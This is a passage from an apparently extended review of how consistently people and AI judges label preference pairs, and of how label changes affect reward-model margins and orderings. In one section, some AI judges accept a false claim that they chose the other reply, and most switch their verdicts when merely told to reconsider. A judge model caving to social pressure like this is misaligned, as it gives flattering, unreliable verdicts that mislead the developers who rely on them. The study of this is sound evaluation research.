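The researchers also tested how this inconsistency affects a model trained on the answers. They fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session, then had every model choose between the patients in all possible pairs (5.76 million in Study Two). Models fitted to two sessions of the same person picked the same patient in an average of 80.9% of pairs in Study One and 79.6% in Study Two.

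Some of that disagreement would arise even if people were perfectly consistent, because 60 answers are not much data for fitting a model. To measure this, the researchers replaced each participant's answers with those of a fixed rule that favours whoever has waited longer, breaks ties by the number of elderly dependents, then by years gained, and so on. Models fitted to different sessions of these artificial answers agreed on 88.6% of pairs. So about 11 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement in Study Two would be expected from consistent participants, which leaves about 9 to be explained by changes in their answers. A simpler kind of model gave a smaller gap, with 82.7% agreement for real participants and 89.3% for the fixed rule.

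Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But random mistakes would also lower the agreement, even if a person's way of deciding never changed, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from this comparison. A strict order of priorities may also be easier to learn than the way people actually decide. Whatever the cause, two models trained on the same person's answers from different days would give the kidney to different patients in about one in five of the possible pairs.

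Models of different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, only about six points less than models of the same person on different days. The small gap makes people seem more alike than they are, because the models of different people each learned from all of a participant's sessions and so had up to ten times as much data and less random error. Most reward models pool answers from many people, which averages out some of each person's inconsistency. The kidney models are closer to an assistant personalised for one user, where there are no other people's answers to include in the average.

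### Which changes count

A single flip rate counts every change equally, but in one study of writing style, most of the changes were between two labels of little interest. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether the phrase "rather than" annoys readers. The phrase has become far more common in research papers since people began writing them with AI. Two of the researchers marked 1,000 uses of it as annoying, legitimate or unsure, without knowing which papers the uses came from. Each also saw 80 of the passages a second time, mixed in with the rest, without being told.

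One annotator kept 61 of the 80 labels and the other kept 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else. Seven of one person's labels moved into or out of the category that the study was about, but the changes mostly cancelled out, as described earlier, and the category's total fell by only one.

Across all labels, the two annotators disagreed with each other on 26% of the passages and with themselves on 20%, so their own inconsistency could explain about three-quarters of their disagreement, much as in the four language tasks. But Zamaraeva and colleagues attribute the disagreement more to differences between the two annotators than to inconsistency within each. The results for the "annoying" label support this view. Exactly one of the two found the use annoying in 12% of the passages, but only nine of the 160 repeats (6%) changed into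 or out of that category. Of the 32 changes, 22 were between "legitimate" and "unsure". Overall figures can therefore exaggerate the inconsistency in a particular label as well as hide it.

Nine changes is a small sample, and both annotators were authors who expected newer papers to annoy them more. In a later set of passages, the first annotator also gave all ten hidden repeats the same labels as before.

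Ratings on a scale can change slightly, unlike a choice between two labels. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated how similar two AI replies were on a five-point scale, once overall, once for meaning and once for form. Within each round, each person rated three of the pairs again with the replies in the opposite order, giving 24 repeats for each kind of rating. The average change was 0.33 points for overall similarity, 0.25 for form and 0.21 for meaning, and no rating changed by more than one point. Different people's ratings were more than one point apart in 16% to 22% of comparisons, depending on the kind of similarity.

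These results are the best evidence here that people can judge AI text consistently, and Qiu and colleagues describe the stability as high. But the repeats came as few as 12 items after the originals, so people may well have remembered them. Only 53 of the 72 ratings (74%) stayed exactly the same, which is close to the two-week figures for labels. How much these changes matter depends on how a developer uses the ratings. If the developer averages them, a one-point change has little effect. But if the developer counts 4 and 5 as "similar" and everything below as "different", a change from 3 to 4 reverses the label.

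In the study with the longest interval, *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, one reader divided three myths into passages and gave each passage one of seven labels, such as "disruption" or "negotiation", then did it again between five weeks and ten months later. The divisions were fairly stable, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.73, but kappa for the labels was only between 0.17 and 0.29. The reader had invented the labels, so inexperience cannot explain the difference.

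Many of the changes followed a pattern. In two of the myths, the reader used much the same sequence of labels each time but often began one of them a step earlier or later. In one myth this happened 30 times, when about 12 would be expected by chance. A label-by-label comparison counts each shift as a change of mind about every affected line, although the reader's view of the story had hardly changed. Deciding whether a passage is a "negotiation" is probably harder than deciding whether a reply is harmful, but the study suggests that someone can be consistent about one part of a judgment but not another.

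### Agreement that depends on when people work

The draws model treats two people's labels on an item as independent of when they were made. A corpus of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, casts doubt on that. Three native speakers labelled the tweets for sentiment in eight batches. The overall kappa was 0.76, which *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes as excellent, but kappa for individual batches fell by more than 32 points over the course of the work. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that the annotators labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. This version of kappa assumes that chance agreement on three labels is one third, so these values correspond to raw agreement of about 99% and 77%.

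These figures measure agreement between people, not how often any of the three would have changed their own label. Still, the same three people can produce very different agreement figures depending on their schedule. Fatigue may partly explain this, since two of the annotators increasingly gave long runs of the same label. The 99% agreement on sentiment is also high enough to raise the suspicion that annotators working at the same time were talking to or copying each other. If so, the high figures would be a poor guide to how much they would agree if they worked alone. Neither working speed nor the language of the tweets had a meaningful association with agreement. Most of the confusion was between "negative" and "neutral".

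### Failing to notice a swapped choice

None of these studies asked people to choose the better of two AI replies and then choose again. An experiment on "choice blindness" comes close and is easy to mistake for a test of stability. In the original version, psychologists asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and found that people noticed only 13% of the swaps.

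*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when their preference labels are swapped. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset made by the AI company Anthropic. After some of the choices, participants saw the reply they had chosen on a new page and had to give a reason for choosing it. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice. Participants pointed out the mistake in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 missed all four swaps.

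One participant chose a reply explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page then displayed the other reply, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu concludes that people partly construct their preferences while they are being asked about them. That would fit with labels changing on reannotation, but the experiment does not measure such changes, because participants never compared the two replies again after making their choices. Someone who did not report a swap may have trusted the page, skimmed the text or decided not to bother complaining, and might still make the original choice if asked again. The written reasons offer some support for this. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the reason matched the reply the participant had originally chosen, in 21% it matched the reply shown in its place, and in 35.5% it was too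 vague to match either. AI raters did most of this sorting. Wu lists test-retest stability as a subject for future work.

The experiment includes one real case of reannotation, though by different people. The participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, which gives a flip rate of 44%. If every pair had the same probability of receiving its more common label, 56% agreement would put that probability at about 0.67, not far above the 0.6 used for the invented contested items. The figure may not hold for the whole dataset, because Wu had filtered the pairs by length and by how much the replies differed, and the crowdworkers may have judged by different standards from the original annotators. The 44% disagreement could be mostly inconsistency, as in the language tasks, or mostly real differences, as with the kidneys.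 Finding out would require giving the same people the same pairs again.

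## How often AI judges change their own verdicts

Researchers can easily ask a language model to judge the same pair 50 times, because each call normally starts with no record of earlier ones. Repeated AI verdicts are therefore closer to independent samples than repeated human verdicts, since people may remember their first answer.

### Why the same call can give a different verdict

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures favour the more probable tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most probable one.

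A judge at temperature zero often gives different verdicts on the same input, although in theory it should always give the same one. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) lists likely causes from earlier research but doesn't test them. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the order of the additions can depend on which requests share a batch. Some models also pass each token to one of several sub-networks, and that choice can depend on the other requests too. When two tokens are almost equally likely, these tiny differences can change which one the judge picks, and everything it writes afterwards may be different.

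Rewording the prompt or swapping the order of the replies changes the input, so even a judge with no randomness can change its verdict. For example, it may pick whichever reply comes first.

### Fifty verdicts on the same pair

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose the better of two replies on 29 tasks, 50 times per task, at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a task differed from its majority verdict, a share Yagubyan calls the flip rate. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because the instability was concentrated in a few tasks. For each judge, eight of the 29 tasks (28%) had a flip rate above 20%, while at least eight had unanimous verdicts.

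Yagubyan interprets the average minority share to mean that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun. The real figure is probably higher, because the minority share understates how often two verdicts differ. On the 15 harder tasks, the minority share averaged 23.6%, so two verdicts would differ about 36% of the time. On the other 14, it averaged 2.9%, so they would differ about 6% of the time. Across all 29 tasks, the flip rate would be roughly 21%.

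These figures come from a deliberately hard test of two models that are no longer current. Yagubyan chose pairs of replies similar in quality, and the judges gave the two sets average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The order of the replies also varied at random between repeats, which may explain some of the changes. At temperature zero, the average minority share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, although GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts still split evenly on one task.

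A developer can make the labels steadier by asking the judge several times and recording the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Three repeats raised this to about 90%, and 11 raised it to 95%. The easier tasks needed three repeats to reach 95%. The harder ones needed 15 to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough to reach 95%.

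Under the draws model, close items need many repeats because the number required grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between p and one half. If p is 0.6, about 65 repeats are needed for the majority to match the judge's more common verdict 95% of the time. If p is 0.55, about 270 are needed. Even the 50-run majority is an uncertain reference for such items, since at a p of 0.6 it would tie or go the other way about one time in ten.

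Repeating a judgment more times also shows only the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested a small Qwen model on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges. The majority verdict was correct on 46.3% of items with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The errors in the model's votes correlated at 0.94 or more, so when it was wrong about an item once, it was usually wrong every time.

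### Larger tests and newer judges

Ayyagari ran four Google and Anthropic models as judges, ten times each at temperature zero. In each run, the judge made 5,000 comparisons, between replies from ten models and those of an older reference model on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts. The flip rate, which is how often two runs gave different verdicts on the same comparison, was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini changed its verdict at least once on about one comparison in eight. On those comparisons, two runs differed about 40% of the time, as expected if the ten verdicts typically split eight to two or seven to three.

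The flip rate also depends on what the judge is comparing. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared two Gemini models in a pilot study, its flip rate was 2.9%, more than 20 times as high as in the main test. The pilot also collected verdicts as free text rather than in a fixed format, which may explain part of the difference.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) found a much higher rate with GPT-4.1, again at temperature zero. For each of 500 prompts from a later version of Arena-Hard, the judge compared two fixed replies, one from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini, both also OpenAI models. It judged each pair in both orders, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts to get a win, a loss or a tie. Three runs with the same setup on the same day gave GPT-4.1 mini overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but on average 21.2% of the outcomes differed between any two runs.

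These real data show the same pattern as the invented example of the 1,200 chatbot replies. Between the first two runs, 105 verdicts (a fifth) changed, 56 towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. The net shift was not significant (McNemar's statistic = 0.47), so a developer who compared only the totals would have had no reason to suspect that so many verdicts had changed.

Part of the gap between Yorke's figure and Ayyagari's arises because each of Yorke's outcomes combines two calls, and a change in either can alter the outcome. For instance, a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other count as a win. But when Yorke counted these cases as ties, the flip rate fell only to 19.3%.

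Most of the changes were on close calls, as the sceptic would expect. When a separate run had scored the two replies equally, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when one reply had a wide lead. But these scores came from the judge itself, so a pair can look close because the judge missed an important difference.

When Yorke also told the judge to give only its verdict, without reasoning first, and dropped some other instructions, the flip rate fell to 5.6%. One likely reason is that a long written argument contains many points where a small rounding difference can change the verdict. But the outcomes under these new instructions differed from those of the standard setup on 41.6% of the prompts, mostly because the judge called far more ties. Across 17 runs covering eight versions of the instructions, only 26.4% of the prompts had the same outcome every time.

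Some newer judges look steadier. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (November 2026) examined how judges check whether documents are current. The researchers sent many of their prompts a second time, and the scores changed on seven of 1,152 items for GPT-5.5, eight for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12 for Claude Opus 4.5 and none for Gemma 4 26B, or at most about 1% for any model. This was an imperfect test of repeatability. The researchers repeated only the prompts they had reused from a pilot, so the rate among repeated prompts may be higher. Most of the earlier replies also came from a slightly different form of the call, which could have caused some of the changes.

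Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, gave 16 judges the same items three to five times at temperature zero. Test-retest reliability, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.943 on a benchmark of chat replies and 0.911 on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.98 on both. But Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in models that have it, and reasoning may make verdicts less repeatable. None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

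### Separating chance from wording and order

Sending an AI judge the same prompt again can reveal randomness in its verdicts, but not sensitivity to the prompt's wording. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, illustrate this with two imaginary judges that each choose reply A half the time. The first chooses at random on every call. The second always gives the same verdict for a given wording, but chooses A for half the possible wordings and B for the rest. Rerunning identical prompts would change half of the first judge's verdicts and none of the second's. If the wording also varied at random, both judges would change half their verdicts.

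Feng and colleagues divide a judge's disagreement with itself into four parts:

total disagreement = call + prompt + order + interaction

The total is the chance that two verdicts on the same item differ when the wording and the order of the replies are drawn at random each time. The call part is the chance that they differ when the wording and order stay the same. The prompt and order parts are the extra disagreement from varying the wording and the order, respectively. The interaction part arises when order matters more under some wordings than others. The calculation resembles the one for Ann and Ben, with prompts in place of people.

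To measure the parts, the researchers wrote 48 versions of a judging prompt with the same meaning. They used each version on 40 items, in both orders, with four calls for each combination. For the model Qwen3.6-27B, they found:

| Source of disagreement | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating the same call | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.011 | 0.054 |
| Order of the replies | 0.055 | 0.178 |

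At temperature zero, a developer who repeated the same call would see the verdict change 0.6% of the time. If the wording and order varied at random, the verdict would change at least 24% of the time. Lowering the temperature reduced the total, but the effect of wording rose nearly fivefold and the effect of order more than threefold. The effect of wording also rose in a second model, Gemma4-31B-IT, and again in both models on 320 new items and 24 new prompts.

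Suppose one wording of a prompt gives verdict A a 60% chance at temperature 1 and another gives it 40%. Both verdicts are mostly random, and the wording matters little. At temperature 0.2, the chances become about 88% and 12%. At temperature 0, the first wording always produces A and the second always produces B. The judge's preference is as weak as before, but the wording now determines the verdict. A developer who chose one of these prompts arbitrarily would get the same label on every rerun and might wrongly conclude that the item was not contested.

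Chance can also make wording look more important than it is. If two prompts each give A a 60% chance, four calls to each will often produce different counts of A, as though the wording had changed the verdict. With K prompts and R calls per combination, this adds (K − 1)/(2KR) times the call part to a simple estimate of the prompt part. For Qwen at temperature 1, it added 0.043, nearly four times the corrected estimate of 0.011. At temperature 0, it added almost nothing. The simple estimate was 0.0546 at both temperatures, so it hid the fivefold rise in the corrected estimate from temperature 1 to temperature 0.

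Another of Yagubyan's results has the same problem. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases, but each majority came from only 20 repeats, so where the verdicts were almost evenly split, the majority could have changed by chance.

Developers often handle order effects by having the judge compare each pair in both orders. A judge that always prefers the reply shown first then gives each reply one vote. Feng and colleagues combined four votes per item, from two prompts in both orders, and found that two-two ties rose from 19% to 39% when Qwen's temperature fell from 1 to 0. In five sets of votes at temperature 0, Qwen had picked the reply shown first all four times in 905 of 929 such ties. The label for a tied item depends on how the developer handles ties.

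Letting Gemma reason before answering raised its call part from 0.013 to 0.093 on 32 items, whereas lowering the temperature reduced it. With reasoning, Gemma's average verdicts also appeared to move closer to the correct answers, so a less repeatable judge may be more accurate.

### Repeatable but wrong

A judge can also repeat its verdicts consistently and still be biased. Norman and colleagues measured position bias by having models judge pairs of replies in both orders and calculating how far the first reply's share of wins was from one half. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability in their study, at 0.992, but also the largest position bias, at 0.192, which means that one position won about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, its kappa with the correct answers was only 0.289. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

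Norman and colleagues call this the consistency-bias paradox. A judge that always picked the first reply would be perfectly consistent, but we would learn nothing about the replies from its verdicts. Only two of the 16 judges showed the pattern to this degree, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a position bias of just 0.004.

Position bias is itself an average, so a judge that favours the first reply on some pairs and the second on others can appear unbiased. The share of verdicts that change when the replies are swapped doesn't have this problem. For the median judge, that share was 9% on the chat benchmark and 17% on JudgeBench. Yang and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the most accurate judges in their study, changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar.

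Some statistics appear to measure a judge's reliability from a single run, without correct answers to compare against. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines one of them, KR-20, which comes from school testing and is high when pupils who get one question right tend to get the others right. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists, and Zhu had constructed the answers so that the correct verdicts were known. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore have scored about the same, so the 0.522 does not show how reliable this judge was.

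In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied in quality. The reliability of the Stroop task similarly depends on how much people differ from one another. Two other statistics appear to measure how often a judge's pass-or-fail decisions are right. The perfect marker scored 0.54 to 0.68 on one and 0.75 to 0.85 on the other, while Claude's accuracy on those decisions was between 90% and 96%.

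Zhu concludes that learning about the judge itself requires either correct labels or several versions of the prompt. Repeating one prompt measures only random variation between calls. Checked against correct labels, Claude accepted 10.4% of the points an answer had left out but rejected only 0.1% of those it contained. Reruns might not reveal such leniency, because a judge can be equally lenient every time.

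A judge can also give the same verdict for different reasons. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested four older models by having them check AI-written staff reviews and career statements against a list of requirements, up to 90 times at temperature zero. More than 99% of the verdicts agreed, but the reasons often differed. When a judge had to check that a review had at most 200 words, its most common word count appeared in only 19% of runs on average. For example, it might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and pass the review both times.

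The word counts are the most worrying part of this result, since at most one of two different counts can be right, and a review close to the word limit could pass or fail depending on which count the judge gives. For questions of tone and style, the most common reason appeared in 35% to 83% of runs, depending on the question. These figures are harder to interpret because, under Shergadwala's method, two reasons count as different if the judge quotes "transform" as an example of an energetic word in one run and "lead" in another, although both could be valid. The agreement on verdicts is also less impressive than it looks, because some requirements were almost always met. On one such requirement, the judges agreed with themselves 99.8% of the time, but their score on a chance-corrected measure was only 0.523.

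### Telling a judge it chose the other reply

Wu repeated the choice-blindness experiment with AI judges. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF. Wu then calmly told them they had chosen the other reply and asked them to explain why it was better. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. People had accepted such claims far more often, but the models had an advantage because their original answers and reasons were still in the conversation.

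When Wu had the models initially give their choice without reasons, four of the 15 became significantly easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. Six models still noticed nearly all the false statements, perhaps because they compared the replies again.

Open disagreement had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu correctly stated which reply the model had chosen but said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model switched 91.4% of the time. Wu also reports that models were easier to mislead about weak preferences, but classed a preference as weak if it went against the dataset's human label, without measuring how strongly the model held it. This result could fit the pattern of instability on close calls, or the models may have been easier to talk out of wrong choices.

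Like the human version, this experiment does not measure how often a judge would change its verdict if asked again from scratch. In ordinary labelling, developers record the first verdict without anyone arguing with it, so Yorke's and Ayyagari's reruns are a better guide to how stable the labels are. Wu's result matters more when judges debate one another or staff question a verdict before the developer records it.

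## What changed labels do to a reward model

Label changes by people or AI judges matter for training only if they affect the finished reward model's scores. Random changes mostly shrink the gap between two replies' scores, while changes that depend on the replies' content can reverse which reply scores higher.

### Random reversals

Suppose 75% of the labels for a certain kind of pair would favour reply A, and a software fault then reverses 20% of all labels at random. A label for A can now arise in two ways. Either the annotator chose A and the fault spared the label, which has probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60, or the annotator chose B and the fault reversed the label, which has probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Reply A now gets 65% of the labels. For any true preference p and any share e of reversed labels:

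observed preference = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two scores is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that A is preferred. When p falls from 75% to 65%, the difference shrinks by 44%, from 1.10 to 0.62, but A still scores higher.

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows why:

observed preference − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

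Randomly reversing a share e of the labels pulls every preference towards 50% by the same factor, and no preference crosses 50% unless e is above one half. Below that level, a reward model trained on unlimited data would still put every pair in the right order, but one trained on limited data makes more mistakes because weaker preferences are harder to detect. To detect a preference as reliably as before, a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are reversed and 25 times as many when 40% are.

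Reversing labels shrinks the score difference most when the preference is strong. If 99% of a pair's labels favour A, reversing 20% of the labels cuts the difference from 4.60 to 1.35. No pair can then have a difference above 1.39, because at most 80% of its labels will agree.

Reannotating pairs affects a reward model differently from reversing labels at random. If annotators relabel pairs with a p of 0.75, 37.5% of the labels change on average, but A still gets 75% of all labels and the score difference is still 1.10. Reversing 37.5% of the labels at random would cut the difference to 0.25. Experiments that reverse labels therefore simulate a drop in label quality. After a second round of equal quality, a model would learn from a different random sample and could order some pairs differently, especially close ones. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) describes more generally how any randomness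 in data collection means that the same training procedure could have produced a different model.

### Changes that depend on the replies

The formula assumes that every label is equally likely to change. Suppose instead that new instructions make annotators more cautious, so they reverse 40% of the labels that favoured a direct answer over a cautious one and none of the others. If direct answers used to get 75% of the labels, they now get 0.75 × 0.6 = 45%, and the ordering has reversed. This changes 30% of the labels on these pairs. Reversing 30% of the labels at random would have left direct answers ahead with 60%.

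If such pairs make up 5% of the dataset, the overall flip rate is just 1.5%. More data would not help, because it would only make the model more confident that the cautious answer is better. In the same way, a network in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation learned to copy an annotator's overuse of one label.

Label changes can depend on content in less harmful ways. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and estimates that 39% of the HH-RLHF data is noisy. If labels on ambiguous pairs are more likely to change, but equally likely to change in either direction, the formula still holds for each pair, with a larger e for the ambiguous ones. Their margins shrink more than others, but the two responses in each pair stay in the same order, because reversing them requires changes that favour one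 side.

### Why accuracy can hide the damage

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher, so it stays the same when a margin falls from 1.10 to 0.62. This helps explain an earlier finding by Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They randomly reversed labels in four public datasets, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and concluded that performance was unaffected until they had reversed 30% to 40% of the labels.

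In the paper's own results, however, models trained with 30% of labels reversed kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Thirteen of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90%, and the lowest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on HH-RLHF. If that model's peak accuracy had been 70%, it would have fallen to about 55%. Since guessing gets half the pairs right, the model would have lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

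When Shen and colleagues reversed more labels, the models' predicted probabilities also moved closer to 50%, as the formula predicts. Smaller margins can make the probabilities more accurate when a model is overconfident, as the original models were. On UltraFeedback, a large dataset with AI-generated labels, the typical gap between predicted probabilities and actual results fell from 0.183 to 0.086 with 30% of labels reversed.

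Wu later measured margins and individual orderings as well as accuracy, in a third experiment alongside the two on choice blindness. It used all 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels swapped at random. Wu trained a small model with 86 million parameters five times at each level and a larger one with 2 billion parameters three times, then tested them all on the same 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels. The results for the small model were:

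| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs ordered differently from the clean model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

The last two columns differ because changes in opposite directions cancel out. With 10% of labels swapped, about 970 test pairs changed order. Around 520 went from matching the human label to contradicting it, and around 445 did the reverse, so accuracy hardly changed.

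Wu estimates that swapping 16% of labels halves the small reward model's average margin, and that swapping 33% halves the larger model's. Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged over this range. That is fair when 10% of labels are swapped, but by 30% the small model had lost about a quarter of the accuracy it would lose with completely uninformative labels.

The larger model's margin may have shrunk more slowly because of the model's size, as Wu suggests, but the two models also differ in design. In theory, a model that had learned the observed preferences exactly would lose half its margin by the time 25% of labels were swapped, or sooner if preferences were strong, so the 33% is higher than it should be. Each model was trained on the data only once, and Wu estimated the halving points by fitting a curve to five levels of swapping, so they are approximate.

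The small model mostly became less confident as more labels were swapped. The share of test pairs on which it was confidently right fell from 39% to almost none at 50% swapped, and confident mistakes did not become more common. It also relied more on length, with the correlation between a reply's length and its score rising from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 at 10% swapped and 0.29 at 30%. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, the model still tended to rank longer replies higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. A reward model trained on poor labels can therefore make errors in the same direction, which do not cancel out over many replies.

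The data also contained noisy labels before any were swapped. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the original annotators on only about 63% of pairs. Wu infers from this that 10% to 15% of the labels were noisy, but if both groups mislabeled pairs equally often, the figure would be about 24%.

### How much do models differ when the labels are the same?

A number called the seed controls the random choices in training a reward model, such as the order of the training pairs. Two models trained on identical labels with different seeds will rank some pairs differently, so different seeds, rather than swapped labels, may explain part of the 11%.

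Wu does not report how often two clean models disagreed. A statistical test distinguished the five models trained with 10% of labels swapped from the five clean ones, so the swaps probably had some effect of their own, but its size is unclear. A straight line through the figures for 10% and 30% swapped would reach about 7% at zero, so more than half of the 11% might appear without any swaps. This is a rough guess, since the true curve may be steeper near zero. The rise from 11% to 20% and then 44% is much better evidence that label changes affect orderings.

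Reward models can differ in accuracy even when they are trained on the same labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their seed, then made five reward models from each. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the standard deviation of the 25 models' accuracy was between 0.4 and 0.7 points, depending on model size. The 0.9-point fall in Wu's experiment is not much larger.

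The 25 models agreed much less about new replies. Given 16 replies to the same prompt, two reward models with different pretraining seeds ranked different replies first more than half the time. Agreeing on the best of 16 is harder than agreeing on the order of a pair, because several of the 16 may be almost equally good. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often. Since all of Wu's small models started from the same pretrained model, their disagreement is probably at the lower end of this range.

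Differences between seeds may also depend on the subject. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. They tested them on the four parts of RewardBench, a benchmark of reply pairs for reward models, and calculated how much the ten scores varied for each pair. Scores ran from 1 to 20, and the median variances were:

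| Subset | Score of the better reply | Difference between the two replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

These data show that reward models are far less stable on safety than on reasoning, but not that they are least stable on safety. The scores of single replies do vary most across models on safety, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. But one model might give both replies two points more than another does, which makes no difference in training. Subtracting one reply's score from the other's removes such offsets. The resulting differences vary most on chat and second most on safety. The mean variances give the same order, at 2.37 for chat and 1.56 for safety.

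The ten models may also be more alike than independently built ones. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, a companion paper by Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), describes an ensemble of ten reward models that all start from the same pretrained model, Gemma-2B-it. Going by the results of Eisenstein and colleagues, models with separate pretraining would disagree more.

The number of pairs in which the higher-scoring reply changes depends on the variance of the score difference and also on the size of its average. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF with the pairs in a different order each time. In one pair, a user asks for a singer's home address, and one reply refuses while the other provides an address. The refusal scored 9.16 points higher on average, with a standard deviation of 0.99.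 In another pair, a user wants help planning a running routine, and both replies ask what kind the user has in mind. The average difference was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.22.

The scores for the address vary more than four times as much, but no model is likely to favour giving it out. On the running routine, about half of the models would favour each reply. This fits the sceptic's argument that unstable orderings tend to involve replies of about equal value.

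An overall benchmark score can also hide this kind of instability. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that across five seeds, a reward model's overall score on the newer RewardBench 2 varied by about 0.011, but its score in one category varied by 0.072. The researchers link the larger variation to the difficulty of distinguishing subtly different replies.

### Close pairs and clear pairs

Labels change most often on close calls, so it matters how much those labels influence the model. In another part of the experiment, Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs with either the smallest or the largest margins. Swapping labels on the closest pairs changed 40% of the small model's test orderings, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random. Swapping them on the clearest pairs changed 23%. The larger model showed the same pattern, with its margins nearly disappearing after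 swaps on the closest pairs but staying largely intact after swaps on the clearest.

If this is right, a reward model depends most on the labels that are most likely to change. We would expect the opposite from the formula. Reversing every label on a pair that splits annotators 50–50 changes nothing on average, and reversing a 55–45 split only makes it 45–55, but reversing a 95–5 split gives the model strong evidence for the wrong answer.

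Wang and colleagues ranked the HH-RLHF training pairs by their ten reward models' average margin in favour of the recorded choice, then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on either of the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the lowest fifth improved the models trained on that data.

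The two results may be about different kinds of pairs. The lowest pairs in Wang and colleagues' ranking are those where the models scored the rejected reply higher, so many of the labels were probably mistakes. In the validation data, GPT-4's labels matched the human labels for 16.4% of the 500 lowest-ranked pairs, 54.4% of pairs with margins near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 highest-ranked pairs. Reversing the lowest labels would therefore have corrected more errors than it introduced.

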